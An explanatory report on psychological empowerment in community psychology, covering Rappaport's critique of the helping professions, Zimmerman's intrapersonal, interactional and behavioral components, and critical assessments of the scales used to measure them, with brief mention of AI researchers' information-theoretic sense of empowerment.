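# Psychological empowerment in community psychology, and what AI objectives based on control over states leave out

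## Where the theory comes from and what it is a theory of

Psychological empowerment is a concept from community psychology, which studies people together with the neighborhoods, organizations and institutions they belong to. It describes how people gain some control over what happens in these settings through their beliefs, understanding and actions. Community psychologists, most of them American, developed it between about 1980 and 1995. Much of their evidence comes from block associations, churches, self-help groups and other places where ordinary people have a chance to run something.

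The word "empowerment" was used politically before there was a theory of it. Perkins (2010), in *Empowerment*, traces the current usage to Barbara Solomon's 1976 book *Black Empowerment*, about social work in oppressed communities, and the outlook behind it to the civil rights and liberation movements of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1977, Peter Berger and Richard Neuhaus took up the word in a monograph for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They wanted churches, neighborhood groups and voluntary associations to take over work that government programs were doing. They called these bodies "mediating structures" because they stand between families and large impersonal institutions. In Perkins's view, the term has been ambiguous from the start, and politicians of the right and the left have since attached it to almost anything.

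### Rappaport's case against the helping professions

Julian Rappaport, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, brought the idea of empowerment into community psychology in 1981 as a criticism of his own profession. He argued that when experts design and manage programs, they tend to treat people in distress as passive, childlike and unable to act in their own interest, or as "personified needs," in the words of Perkins's summary. Rappaport accepted that people sometimes need assistance, information or expert advice, but he thought they should still have as large a part as possible in designing and controlling the help, partly as a matter of justice and partly because he expected the help to work better that way.

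Rappaport (1987) made the argument at greater length in *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention*, much of it about vocabulary. When someone gets better without professional treatment, clinicians speak of "spontaneous remission" or a "placebo effect", as if the recovery were an error to control for. Such terms hide people's ability to help themselves and each other. They also make help look like a scarce resource that professionals hold and distribute. Rappaport mentions an agency for elderly people in Massachusetts whose work changed drastically once it stopped presenting itself as a service provider and became a membership organization.

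Rappaport's most detailed case is a mutual help organization in Illinois for former mental patients, which the members ran themselves. It grew from a handful of groups to almost 100 across the state in less than four years. Every member got a formal role, however well or badly they were functioning, and the groups deliberately had more jobs than people to fill them. Some members only attended meetings. Others learned to comfort their peers, took responsibility for a small group, or dealt with outsiders on the organization's behalf. Rappaport says that only a subset of those who joined changed from help seekers to help givers. He describes no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the roles and how much from already recovering members being more likely to take them on.

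The other strand of the argument concerns what William Ryan, in a 1971 book, had called blaming the victim, which means finding the cause of a social problem in the people who suffer from it. Rappaport thought many mental health programs did this, including programs with the respectable aim of prevention. If a course taught children social skills, he would want to know whether test scores went up, but also what the course communicated to the children in it and to those left out, and how it affected the teachers, the climate of the school and its policies.

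In 1981 he had gone further and presented empowerment and prevention as incompatible. By 1987 he thought this was a mistake. He now saw prevention as a strategy for dealing with problems early, and empowerment as what the field studies and tries to bring about. A preventive program may or may not promote empowerment. He compared prevention to a stitch in time, which may save nine but makes a dress useless for carrying things if it sews up the pockets.

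Rappaport is unusually frank that much of the theory is commitment rather than evidence. He follows the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn in holding that scientists first adopt a new theory partly on faith, act as if it were true, and only then find ways to test it. The paper ends with eleven assumptions and hypotheses, some of them testable, such as that settings do best when they are small enough to give every member a meaningful role and large enough to obtain resources. The last is harder to accept as it stands. It holds that empowerment is not a scarce resource that people use up, and that it tends to expand resources once people adopt it as an ideology. That may well be true inside a mutual help group, but two groups that want opposite decisions from the same city council cannot both get them.

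### Mastery over what, and by whom

Rappaport defines empowerment as a process by which people, organizations and communities "gain mastery over their affairs". He also draws on dictionary definitions, in which to empower is to enable or to give authority, possibly for a specific purpose. He concludes that a person is empowered to do some particular thing, within limits, and that how far control in one part of life carries over to others is a question for research. He also concludes that empowerment always refers to a relationship, so one has to know what, or whom, the person has authority over.

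The definition also covers more than persons. Community psychologists usually distinguish three levels, and at each of them they separate empowering processes, the experiences and activities through which people gain control, from empowered outcomes, the results that a researcher can measure afterwards. Perkins and Zimmerman (1995), in *Empowerment Theory, Research, and Application*, give illustrations that have become standard:

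| Level | Empowering processes | Empowered outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Taking part in community organizations | Perceived control in a specific situation; skill in mobilizing resources |
| Organization | Collective decision making; shared leadership | Growth; networks with other organizations; leverage over policy |
| Community | Collective action to reach government, media and other resources | Pluralism; coalitions of organizations; resources that residents can get at |

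At the individual level, Perkins cites Susan Saegert's long study of low-income residents, mostly minority women, in New York housing cooperatives. The residents learned to lead their buildings' organizations and also reported gains in their work and in raising their children. At the organizational level, the members of the Illinois mutual help organization shared in running it, and it became a major mental health resource for the state. At the community level, Perkins and Zimmerman point to a statewide coalition of local task forces against alcohol and drug problems, an approach that tries to bring together families, schools, workplaces, media and civic organizations.

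The levels influence one another, but one cannot be inferred from another. *Taking Aim on Empowerment Research* (Zimmerman, 1990) illustrates this with a study of neighborhood associations by David Chavis and Abraham Wandersman, who found that residents may develop a sense of control even when they see no change in their group's power. An association can therefore be *empowering*, meaning that its members benefit psychologically, without being *empowered*, meaning that it influences policy and survives. An organizer who wants both has to work on both, because changes in decision making and social climate help the members, while expansion and alliances with other groups help the association.

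Perkins would rather drop the outcome half of the scheme, at least for political and civic leadership. He argues that far too many studies are about how to make people feel empowered, and too few are about how people can get the power to improve their material conditions. This criticism is fair for the individual row of the table, where one of the two outcomes is a perception, but it applies less to the other two rows, where policy leverage and accessible resources are material outcomes.

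### Why "psychological" and not just "individual"

By 1990, much of community psychology's research on empowerment consisted of questionnaires that individuals filled in, even though the field had taken up the concept partly to stop psychologists from looking only at individuals. Marc Zimmerman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, agreed that a narrow focus on individuals was a danger, but he wanted to keep the individual level of analysis. He proposed separating two ways of studying a single person.

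The individually oriented conception, as Zimmerman calls it, treats empowerment as a personality trait like extraversion, which a person has to some degree and carries from place to place. *Psychological* empowerment also belongs to one person, and it includes the motivation to control and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what a situation requires. But it describes the person in a particular environment, and it also includes collective action, skills and cultural awareness. Zimmerman wanted to understand how a person's mind and surroundings interact to help or hinder control.

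Zimmerman's example is a group of citizens who want to stop toxic dumping in their community. A petition by registered voters may be the best way to influence an elected official. An industry executive, who doesn't face election, may respond more to a protest march in his or her own neighborhood or a boycott of the product. Whether the citizens are empowered depends in part on whether they know which tactic is likely to influence whom, which an inventory of personality traits would not measure. Zimmerman adds that an empowered person may have no real political power and may not always choose well, but still understands which choices are available.

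He suggested that the trait conception may be antithetical to empowerment, and Rappaport's argument helps explain why. If empowerment is a trait, a low score is a fact about the person, and the remedy is to repair that person. The explanation then leaves out the school, the landlord or the agency, which is the victim blaming that the concept was supposed to prevent.

Twenty years later, Perkins still found too much research at the individual level. He argues that if empowerment were only about individual control, existing concepts such as self-efficacy would more than suffice. Zimmerman could agree with that, but the two differ over what counts as empowerment. Zimmerman's examples of what mastery might mean for someone include influencing a city council, staying out of an institution and coping with a divorce. Perkins defines empowerment as collective, so he does not count mastering one's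 own fears or addictions, however valuable that is. Most research on psychological empowerment follows Zimmerman's broader usage, which makes empowerment harder to distinguish from ordinary coping.

Zimmerman later set out three assumptions about psychological empowerment: it takes different forms in different people, takes different forms in different settings, and can change over time. He illustrates the second with an assembly-line worker who feels alienated at work and empowered as a deaconess. A single general score would misrepresent her in both settings. He therefore doubts that a universal measure is feasible or even appropriate, and thinks researchers have to build their measures for the people and setting they are studying.

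This lets the theory account for context but makes it hard to define precisely, which worried Perkins and Zimmerman. They counted 96 articles with the root "empower" in the title or abstract in the psychological literature from 1974 to 1986, and 686 journal articles from 1987 through 1993, many of them using the word loosely. They also warned against treating empowerment as a cure for everything. For example, a teenager who tries to exert control in his neighborhood by confronting a gang may only make his life worse.

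### Three components and a network

Zimmerman proposed that psychological empowerment has three components. The intrapersonal component is a person's beliefs about their own control, competence and efficacy in a given setting, and their wish to exert control there. The interactional component is the person's understanding of the setting, its resources and who or what causes outcomes in it, along with the skills to use that understanding. The behavioral component is what the person does to influence outcomes, such as joining, organizing or leading.

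Zimmerman presents the three as a nomological network, a term from the theory of psychological testing for a map of how a concept's parts relate to each other and to things researchers can observe. Researchers cannot measure empowerment directly, but they can predict which observations should go together and then check. Zimmerman's 1986 dissertation, which Rappaport describes, is an early part of such a map. He studied college students and community residents who took part in organizations ranging from self-help groups to political action on the left and the right. In both samples, a range of psychological measures combined into one dimension made up of a sense of civic duty, political efficacy (the belief that one can influence politics) and perceived personal competence. People who scored higher on this dimension were less alienated and more willing to lead, and scores on the measures differed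 with how much people participated. If these links had not appeared, either the measures or the theory would have needed revision. However, the dissertation used cognitive, motivational and personality measures, so they captured more about people's beliefs than about their understanding of their settings.

### Two other uses of the word

Management research has a construct of the same name. Gretchen Spreitzer, whose work appears in the collection that Perkins and Zimmerman introduced, studied middle managers and divided their empowerment into meaning, competence, self-determination and impact. These are, roughly, whether the work matters to the manager, whether the manager feels able to do it, whether he or she feels free to decide how, and whether it seems to make a difference. Perkins and Zimmerman describe the four as a subdivision of the intrapersonal component. Spreitzer treats innovative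 behavior as a possible consequence of empowerment, whereas Zimmerman treats action as part of it. None of her four dimensions concerns knowledge of how the organization works, so a manager could score high on all of them and have little idea who decides the budget. This report uses "psychological empowerment" only in the community psychologists' sense.

AI researchers use "empowerment" in yet another sense, as a measure, in bits of information, of how much control an agent's actions give it over the future states of its surroundings. Some of these researchers train AI assistants to increase this control for the people they assist.

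## Perceived control and competence (the intrapersonal component)

Zimmerman's intrapersonal component has four parts. Domain-specific perceived control is the belief that one's own actions make a difference in a particular area of life, such as work, family or local politics. Self-efficacy is confidence about a specific task, such as speaking at a public hearing. Perceived competence is a broader sense of being good at what the setting requires. Motivation to control is the wish to have a say, which a person can lack even when they hold the other beliefs. For example, a woman who chaired her block association for ten years may be sure she could do it again but not want to.

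In 1990 Zimmerman also listed locus of control, a person's expectation that outcomes depend either on his or her own actions or on outside forces. Julian Rotter, whose 1966 monograph made the concept famous, used it to mean a general expectation that people carry from one situation to the next, so it fits awkwardly into a component that is supposed to be specific to a setting. Hanna Levenson later divided the outside forces into chance and powerful other people. This distinction matters here because a tenant who thinks her landlord decides everything in the building may be right.

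### Why the theory includes beliefs

Zimmerman argues for including beliefs because people who doubt they can achieve a goal seldom learn what it would take, or try. A resident who is certain the council will ignore her has little reason to find out which committee handles zoning. On this account, beliefs give people the initiative they need for the other two components.

Zimmerman himself mentions people who seem to contradict this because they have low self-esteem but are active in an organization and well informed about it. I don't think they actually contradict it.

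Self-esteem is a person's overall opinion of themselves, while Zimmerman's argument concerns doubt about achieving a particular goal. A man with low self-esteem may still be confident that he can get a clinic to change its opening hours, perhaps because he has watched his group do something similar.

The harder case is people who work for a goal they doubt can be reached. Some sign petitions they expect to fail, out of duty, anger or loyalty to friends. Others doubt their own abilities but trust their group. Zimmerman discusses a 1989 conference paper in which C. Van Uchelen objected that concepts such as self-efficacy cover only individual action and perception and leave out control that people experience as part of a collective. The argument therefore holds as a tendency, which is all the word "seldom" implies. Taking part may also make people feel capable.

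### Self-efficacy, self-esteem and competence

Self-efficacy is one part of the intrapersonal component, so a person can have it while lacking other parts, such as perceived control. An accountant who is sure that she can go through the city budget and write a clear objection to it has high self-efficacy for that task. If she also thinks that the council settles the budget in private and never reads objections, she has little perceived control over the budget. Albert Bandura, who introduced the concept of self-efficacy in 1977, likewise distinguished expecting to be able to do something from expecting it to have the desired result.

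A person can have high self-esteem but be low on the intrapersonal component. For example, a retired surgeon may think very well of himself but assume that nobody like him could influence the local school board, and he may not want to. Conversely, an activist may have low self-esteem but want to influence the board and believe she can.

General competence is what a person can do, whatever they believe about their abilities. An experienced union organizer who moves to a country whose language and politics she doesn't know is still competent, but she may reasonably feel that she can't influence anything there. Someone else may have no talent for organizing and be convinced that he is a natural leader.

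These distinctions don't fully answer Perkins's complaint that existing concepts would suffice if empowerment were only about individual control. The intrapersonal component consists largely of ideas that psychologists already had, but Zimmerman tied them to a setting and combined them with understanding and action.

### Eleven measures and one dimension

If the ideas belong together, people's scores on them should vary together in some orderly way. Zimmerman and Rappaport (1988), in *Citizen participation, perceived control, and psychological empowerment*, tested this with eleven measures of personality, cognition and motivation. The earlier work they cite includes Rotter's and Levenson's on locus of control, a scale for the desire for control, and a measure of political efficacy. The three studies come from Zimmerman's 1986 dissertation of the same title, whose main result Rappaport had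 already described.

The first study, done in a laboratory, grouped people by the kinds of situations they said they would take part in: only those that mattered to them personally, only those that mattered to the community, both, or neither. The second grouped people by their actual involvement in community activities and organizations, and the third repeated the second with a different population. In all three, people who reported more participation scored higher on the measures. The results were weaker in the laboratory than for actual participation, perhaps because it is easy to say that one would join something.

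Zimmerman and Rappaport then used discriminant function analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates groups the researcher has already defined. Four groups can differ along as many as three dimensions. For instance, people willing to act for the community might have stood out on one combination of measures and people willing to act for themselves on another. Only one dimension was statistically significant, and Zimmerman and Rappaport identified it as psychological empowerment.

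The method constructs this dimension to separate people by how much they participate, so its link with participation is not independent evidence for the theory. Its links with leadership and alienation are more informative, because neither was among the eleven measures. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

In 1992, Zimmerman and other colleagues analyzed data from the Detroit Area Study, which covered a large random sample of city and suburban residents. As in 1988, one dimension combining several measures of perceived control separated people by how much they took part in community organizations and activities. In 1988, the researchers had interpreted this dimension as psychological empowerment as a whole. In 1992, they treated it as the intrapersonal component alone and participation as the behavioral component, so the result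 now linked two parts of the concept.

In the Detroit data, participation also appeared to be more strongly associated with these beliefs for African American respondents than for white respondents. Taking part may do more for people whom other institutions have given less control, or African American residents who already felt effective may have been especially likely to join. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

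### The Sociopolitical Control Scale

In 1991 Zimmerman and J. H. Zahniser published the Sociopolitical Control Scale, a shorter alternative to the eleven separate measures, to assess people's beliefs about their capabilities in social and political life. According to *Measuring the Intrapersonal Component of Psychological Empowerment* (Peterson, Lowe and colleagues, 2006), they drew items from ten existing instruments and kept 17 whose content fit the concept and whose answers correlated with two measures of community involvement.

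The 17 items form two subscales. Eight measure leadership competence, for example "I can usually organize people to get things done." Nine measure policy control, for example whether people like the respondent have plenty of ways to have a say in government. In three samples, the reliability of the subscales, measured by Cronbach's alpha, ranged from .75 to .78. Alpha approaches 1 as people's answers to the items in a scale become more consistent, and researchers often treat .70 as the minimum acceptable value.

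The second selection rule makes the scale less useful as evidence for the theory. Zimmerman and Zahniser discarded items whose answers didn't correlate with involvement, so a correlation between the finished scale and involvement results partly from how they chose the items. New samples can show that the correlation wasn't due to chance, but not that perceived control in general, including the kinds the discarded items measured, correlates with participation.

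The wording of the items was also a problem. Nine of the 17 are negative, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Peterson and colleagues gave the original scale to 316 residents of a rural Midwestern community, almost all of them white, and to about half of a sample of 750 in a large Northeastern city, where most respondents were African American or Hispanic. They then tested how well a model with two factors, leadership competence and policy control, fit the answers. On a common fit index, where researchers usually look for at least .90, the model scored .78 in the first sample and .65 in the second. Much of the poor fit came from the negative items. In the city, answers to all five negative policy items grouped with answers to the other negative items instead of with policy control.

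The other half of the city sample answered a revised scale with only positive items. The fit rose to .91, and the reliabilities were .78 for leadership competence and .81 for policy control. Some of the changes were simple reversals and others were not:

| Subscale | Original item | Revised item |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership competence | "I find it very hard to talk in front of a group" | "I find it very easy to talk in front of a group" |
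| Leadership competence | "I would rather not try something I'm not good at" | "I like trying new things that are challenging to me" |
| Policy control | "Most public officials wouldn't listen to me no matter what I did" | "Most public officials would listen to me" |

Someone who thinks that officials ignore residents until enough of them turn up at a meeting can reject both versions of the last item. Psychologists traditionally mixed positive and negative items because some respondents agree with almost anything. The revised scale has only positive items, so such a respondent gets a top score. Average scores were higher in the half that answered the revised version, 3.87 against 3.53 for leadership competence and 3.83 against 3.54 for policy control, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both this tendency to agree and the milder wording could explain some of the difference.

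Peterson and colleagues built an index of involvement from how often people had taken actions such as signing petitions and going to public meetings, and from their membership and activity in organizations. After adjustment for race, age, gender, education and income, the index correlated at .29 with policy control and at .18 with leadership competence. Squaring these correlations shows that policy control is associated with about 8 percent of the differences in involvement, and leadership competence with about 3 percent. The connection is real but modest, and most of the difference between active and inactive residents is related to other factors.

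Researchers have adapted the scale widely. Two Israeli researchers, Haya Itzhaky and Alan York, translated it into Hebrew to study immigrants in community development work, and in Poland Dorota Kanafa-Chmielewska uses the same two factors. Researchers working on a version for young people compared the usual agree–disagree answers with phrase completion, in which respondents finish a sentence by choosing a point on a graded scale, and found phrase completion superior. That format might also reduce yes-saying, since there is no statement to agree with. The English original also exists in more than one form. EMERGE's *Sociopolitical Control Scale*, an entry in a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, has six answer options, while Peterson and colleagues used five, so average scores from different studies may not be comparable.

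### What a self-report scale cannot show

People can answer a reliable scale consistently and still be wrong about themselves. For example, someone who strongly agrees that officials would listen to her may never have approached one. Her score measures how much influence she believes she has, which may differ from how much she actually has.

Knowledge raises the same difficulty. One policy control item asks whether people agree with the statement "I feel like I have a pretty good understanding of the important political issues." This measures how well informed a person feels. To find out whether she understands how her town is governed, a researcher would have to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as who appoints the planning board.

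The leadership items also don't specify a setting. "I am often a leader in groups" looks much like an item from a test of extraversion, although Zimmerman had warned against treating empowerment as a personality trait. The assembly-line worker in his example, who is alienated at the plant but empowered as a deaconess, would have to decide which groups the item meant. Several items measure a preference for leading over following, so a capable member of a mutual help group who likes to share the work could score low. In the city sample, older respondents scored lower on leadership competence (a correlation of −.22 with age) but were slightly more involved in the community (.12).

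Peterson and colleagues warn that the scale covers one element of the intrapersonal component and doesn't measure psychological empowerment as a whole. This matters because program evaluations often use the scale. If a training course raises participants' scores, they report feeling more able to lead and to influence policy. Evaluators need other measures to find out whether participants also know more about their town or do more in it.

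## Understanding how a setting works (the interactional component)

Suppose a tenant has had no proper heating since November. She wants the landlord to repair it and is sure she can make him, so she already has much of the intrapersonal component. She may still write to the wrong office, or stop paying rent in a city where that gets her evicted. The interactional component covers the knowledge and skills she would need to avoid such mistakes. Zimmerman named it for the dealings between a person and a setting. Many later researchers call it the cognitive component, although that name fits the skills less well.

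### What the tenant needs to know

A tenant needs to know her options, because she can't choose one she has never heard of. Depending on the city, she might complain to the building manager, request an inspection, sue in housing court, organize her neighbors or move out. If she knows only about complaining and moving out, she will probably move when the complaints fail.

The norms of a setting are its written and unwritten rules about how people should behave and what matters. A judge may expect dated photographs and copies of her letters, and may have little patience for the angry speech that finally got the superintendent's attention. A tenants' association may expect a newcomer to come to a few meetings before she proposes a rent strike. If she knows a norm, she might still break it on purpose, but with some idea of the consequences.

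Zimmerman uses the term "critical awareness" for knowing which resources are needed to reach a goal, how to get them and how to manage them. To win in court, the tenant may need a record of indoor temperatures, a copy of her lease, a lawyer and several free mornings. A thermometer is cheap, and a legal clinic may take her case for free if she knows when it is open. Managing her resources means keeping the records in order and not using up her neighbors' goodwill on smaller complaints.

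Causal agents are the people, objects or events that help or hinder her efforts to exert control. The superintendent, whom she sees every day, may have no authority to spend money. The management company may want to replace the boiler, while the owner refuses because he plans to sell the building in spring. If she doesn't know this, she may spend weeks arguing with a superintendent who already agrees with her. The boiler is also a causal agent, and so is a cold spell that prompts the city to send out more inspectors. An inspector can be both a resource and a causal agent.

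Finally, the interactional component includes skills in making decisions, solving problems and leading. The tenant has to choose between an inspection and a lawsuit, work out why the inspector's notice had no effect, and perhaps chair a meeting of twelve neighbors who disagree. Zimmerman expected people to learn such skills in settings where they share in decisions, as the members of the Illinois mutual help organization did. These skills may carry over to new settings better than knowledge of a particular landlord. *Toward Relational Empowerment* (Christens, 2011) mentions an Italian study of people who protested against unwanted land uses and then used the skills and knowledge they had gained in other parts of their lives.

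### Whether action needs understanding

Zimmerman described the interactional component as a bridge between believing that one has control and acting to exert it. The tenant's confidence gives her a reason to do something about the heating, but she has to know about the inspection office before she can call it.

This is plausible for effective action but too strong for action in general. The tenant could stop paying rent tomorrow out of anger, without knowing whether the law allows it or who decides about the boiler, and people also go to meetings because a friend asked them to. Understanding mainly affects whether the action works, and perhaps whether the person has anything else to try when it doesn't.

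A person can also rely on someone else's understanding. If the tenants' association has an experienced organizer, the tenant can sign the form he gives her and appear in court on the day he tells her to. Her heating may come back on as quickly as that of a neighbor who understands every step. The same is true of a client who follows the advice of a lawyer or an AI assistant. But the tenant will have to ask again next winter, and she can't easily tell when the advice is bad. Zimmerman's theory therefore counts her as less empowered than her neighbor, even though both got their heating back. This distinction would matter to Rappaport, who objected to professionals helping people in ways that leave them dependent on professionals, though it may seem fussy to someone who cares only about the repair.

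### Freire and Kieffer

Action can also come first and lead to understanding. This idea is older than Zimmerman's theory, and its best-known source is the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught poor adults to read in the early 1960s. He built his lessons around words from the learners' own lives, such as the Portuguese words for "brick" and "slum", and used them to start discussions about why people lived as they did. He wanted learners to look for the social causes of their poverty instead of seeing it as fate. He called this process *conscientização*, usually translated as "conscientization" or "critical consciousness". Freire thought people also had to act on what they had understood, and that acting would then teach them more. *YPAR as Process* (2026), an article on research that young people carry out themselves, divides critical consciousness into reflection on injustice, motivation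 to change it, and action.

Zimmerman drew on Freire for his idea of critical awareness but gave it a more practical meaning. The tenant has critical awareness in Zimmerman's sense if she knows what she needs to get her heating repaired and how to obtain it. Freire would also have wanted her to ask why buildings in her part of the city go without heating while others don't, and who benefits. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A woman whose cousin works for the management company may know how to get a repair without ever having thought about housing policy, while a sociologist of housing may not know where to file a complaint.

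Charles Kieffer's research, published in 1984, brought the two together. He interviewed 15 people who had become leaders in grassroots organizations and described their development in four stages, which he called eras:

- **Entry.** A threat or an insult to their family or community provokes people to act. They are unsure of themselves and know little about how the authorities work.
- **Advancement.** They find a mentor and supportive peers, and with them begin to see how their problem is connected to social and political arrangements.
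- **Incorporation.** They run into obstacles that don't go away, build up their organizing skills and come to see themselves as leaders.
- **Commitment.** They make participation a lasting part of their lives and look for new places to use what they have learned.

Kieffer compared the sequence to growing up and called the result participatory competence. It consists of a better opinion of one's own abilities, a more critical understanding of the social and political environment, and the resources to act in it. These resemble the three components Zimmerman later proposed. Mentors were very important in Kieffer's account. According to Christens, they gave emotional support and helped people develop critical awareness and research skills.

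Kieffer's leaders started acting before they understood much, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a bridge that people cross in one direction. But 15 interviews can't establish that most activists develop in this order. Kieffer interviewed only people who had become leaders, so his stages leave out anyone who gave up earlier. His interviewees were also describing their own pasts, and people tend to make their pasts sound more orderly than they were.

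More recent evidence is consistent with this. For *Critical Reflection and Cognitive Empowerment among Youth Involved in Community Organizing*, Christens, Morgan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 current and former members of a youth organizing initiative in San Bernardino, California, all of whom identified as Latinx. Most could explain how power and injustice worked in their community, and those who had been involved longer did so much more clearly. Christens, Morgan and colleagues suggest that members may have learned this through cycles of action and reflection, but young people who already thought this way may also have been more likely to stay.

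### The Speer and Peterson scale

In 2000, Paul Speer and N. Andrew Peterson, who later led the revision of the Sociopolitical Control Scale, published a 27-item questionnaire for people involved in community organizing. It covers all three components under the names emotional, cognitive and behavioral. EMERGE lists 14 cognitive items, in three subscales:

| Subscale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
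| Power is developed through relationships | 5 | "Power is collective, not individual." |
| Political functioning | 5 | "Public officials make decisions to please those with power." |
| Shaping ideology | 4 | "How people think about community problems controls what is done about those problems." |

The items resemble the political theorist Steven Lukes's 1974 argument that people exercise power by winning open disputes, by keeping issues off the agenda and by shaping what others want. For instance, the items describe powerful people rewarding their friends, punishing their enemies and keeping many issues out of the news.

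These items cover causal agents, though only in general terms, and perhaps the view of society that Freire wanted learners to reach. Hardly any cover knowing one's options, the norms of a setting, or how to find and manage resources, and none tests a skill. A tenant could get the highest score without knowing that her city has an inspection office. Researchers often report this score as "interactional empowerment", but it measures only a small part of what Zimmerman described.

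### Agreement or understanding

Respondents to Speer and Peterson's scale rate how much they agree with each statement, and more agreement counts as more understanding. The scoring therefore assumes that the statements are true, whereas on an ordinary knowledge test the examiner knows the right answers.

Suppose the tenant lives in a city where one phone call brings an inspector within a week, and the inspectors fine every landlord who breaks the rules, including the mayor's friends. She knows this from experience, so she disagrees that power is always collective and that officials try to please the powerful. She gets a low score because she understands her city well, while a neighbor who distrusts all officials and has never dealt with one gets a high score.

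Some of the items are also in tension with each other. One is that what a community talks about depends on what interests its residents, and another is that the powerful control what information reaches the public. Someone who firmly believes the second has a reason to doubt the first, but must agree with both to get the highest score.

The political assumptions come from the concept itself. Empowerment, in what Perkins calls its "most grandiose sense", includes identifying and understanding all forms and sources of oppression throughout society. A conservative who knows the city council thoroughly, and thinks it treats people fairly, would lack this understanding by definition. Critics can therefore say that the scale measures how far people share community organizers' politics.

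One reply is that any test of understanding needs an answer key, and someone has to choose it. A resident who knows the council's rules could get top marks on a quiz about official procedures without knowing that a developer's lawyer drafts the council's decisions. Speer and Peterson also designed their scale for people in community organizing, many of whom live where officials do ignore individuals. This is consistent with Zimmerman's view that measures should fit a particular population. An organizer might add that a good deal of evidence supports the theory of power in the items.

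Still, this defends the scale only where its items are true, and a researcher would have to check that they are. A measure closer to Zimmerman's theory would ask people who decides about the problem they want to solve, what they would need to influence that person, and what they would do if the first attempt failed. Researchers would then compare the answers with those of people who know the setting well. This would take much more work, and the experts might disagree, but the tenant who knows her inspectors would no longer score below the neighbor who has never dealt with an official.

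### What the scores go together with

If the scale measured the understanding people use when they act, those who act more should usually score higher. Christens, Speer and Peterson (2011) tested this in *Social Class as Moderator of the Relationship Between (Dis)empowering Processes and Psychological Empowerment*, using a 17-item version that includes statements about conflict. They surveyed by telephone a random sample of 490 participants in five organizing initiatives based in religious congregations. The scale was reasonably consistent (alpha = .77). The average score was 4.03 out of 5, so most respondents agreed with most of the statements, perhaps because organizers in this tradition teach that power comes from relationships.

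How often people took part in activities such as meetings to press for a policy change did not significantly predict their scores. Earlier research had linked such participation to only one of the three subscales.

More alienated people, who felt isolated, powerless or unsure that there was anything left to depend on, did agree more with the statements about power. Christens and colleagues think that learning how power works can alienate people because it makes injustice easier to see. It seems at least as likely to me that people who already feel shut out find it easy to agree that the powerful punish their enemies. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show which came first. The alienation measure was also unreliable, with an alpha of .57, and people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored high on both scales.

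Christens and colleagues also conclude that people with less income and education tend to have a sharper analysis of power, because they are more likely to have experienced injustice. The evidence is thin. When they added social class to their statistical model, its coefficient was −.027, which was not significantly different from zero. It grew to −.157 and became significant only after they let the effect of class vary with participation and alienation. In such a model, the class coefficient applies to someone who scores zero on both participation and alienation, unless the scales are first shifted so that zero is the average. Christens and colleagues don't report doing this, and both scales start at 1, so the −.157 may apply to scores that no participant could have.

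Their finding that participation is associated with higher scores mainly among poorer and less educated people is more interesting, but the difference is small. Based on the published coefficients, for people one standard deviation below average in both income and education, each extra point on the six-point participation scale is associated with a score about 0.08 points higher on the five-point power scale. For people one standard deviation above average in both, it is associated with a score about 0.04 points lower.

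### Later measures

Speer, Peterson and colleagues adapted the adult scale for young people in *Youth Cognitive Empowerment* (2019) and tested it at an urban high school in the northeastern United States, where 75 percent of the sampled students were Hispanic. A model that treated the three subscales as parts of one broader factor fit the students' answers adequately. As expected, scores were also related to a measure of social justice orientation. These results support the view that the scale measures something coherent, but they don't answer the critics, who would expect students who care about social justice to agree with the scale's statements whether or not they understood their school or city.

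Some researchers have measured the interactional component differently. Anderson studied psychological empowerment in young women's social lives, using a final sample of 411 psychology students, and assessed this component partly with a measure of social skills. Measuring social skills doesn't require taking a position on how power works. Those skills would help the tenant chair the meeting, but the measure leaves out most of what she needs to know.

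Critical awareness is sometimes measured with very few questions. *Evaluation of Changes in Individual Community-Related Empowerment in Community Health Promotion Interventions*, a study of Estonian programs, used only one item for it, too few to calculate an alpha. The study reports an alpha of .859 for its whole empowerment scale and .883 for self-efficacy. Between 2003 and 2005, self-efficacy, participation, intention and motivation all rose significantly, but critical awareness did not. The programs may have taught people little about how their communities work, but a single question is also a poor way to detect learning.

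Researchers in the Dutch city of Nijmegen started from what people themselves thought they needed to understand. For *A Conceptual Exploration of Psychological Empowerment with Older People* (2024), they held group conversations with 28 people whose average age was 83, using pictures and a story about a ship's captain instead of the word "empowerment". For the cognitive component, they asked which life lessons or insights helped people manage. Some of the resulting cognitive statements were about the challenges of growing old, a very different subject from rewarding friends and punishing enemies. The researchers then sorted all the statements into emotional, cognitive, relational and behavioral components, following Christens's version of the theory, which added relationships as a fourth component. They found many statements hard to assign to only one. Because they had written their follow-up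 questions to match the four components, the sorting can't show that older people would divide the subject this way on their own.

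## Taking part (the behavioral component)

The behavioral component covers what people do to influence outcomes. Someone can feel capable and know exactly how a setting works without taking any action. The action doesn't have to succeed, so a resident who speaks against a new road and loses the vote has still acted in Zimmerman's sense. Getting the desired outcome isn't enough, so a neighbor who took no part hasn't acted in this sense even if the council later drops the road.

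Which actions count depends on the person and the setting. Zimmerman's examples include a former psychiatric patient, a pupil starting high school and a member of a voluntary organization. The former patient might apply for a job, ask his doctor to change a prescription or help run a mutual help group. The pupil might join the school newspaper or ask a teacher to explain a grade. The organization's member might recruit neighbors, chair a committee or write to the mayor. A researcher who counted only letters to the mayor would see the former patient as passive even in a year when he found work and moved into his own apartment.

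In practice, researchers usually count public and collective activities. Christens describes the component as participation in community life, particularly democratic decision making, and most questionnaires fit that description. These questionnaires suit the member of the voluntary organization but would record little of the pupil's first year at school.

### Counting participation

The simplest measure of participation is how often people take part. Peterson, Speer and Peterson (2011), in *Pathways to Empowerment in Substance Abuse Prevention*, interviewed 283 randomly selected residents of a city in the southwestern United States by telephone. They asked how often in the past year each resident had done each of eleven things connected with preventing drug abuse, such as going to a meeting where police discussed local crime, or to a public meeting to press for a policy change. The possible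 answers were never, once, two to four times, and five or more times. Each resident's score was the average of the eleven answers, which were consistent with each other (alpha = .88).

This kind of score rewards variety. If each answer option scores one point more than the last, a resident who tried all eleven activities once gains eleven points, while a resident who only went to the police meeting, but went every week, gains three.

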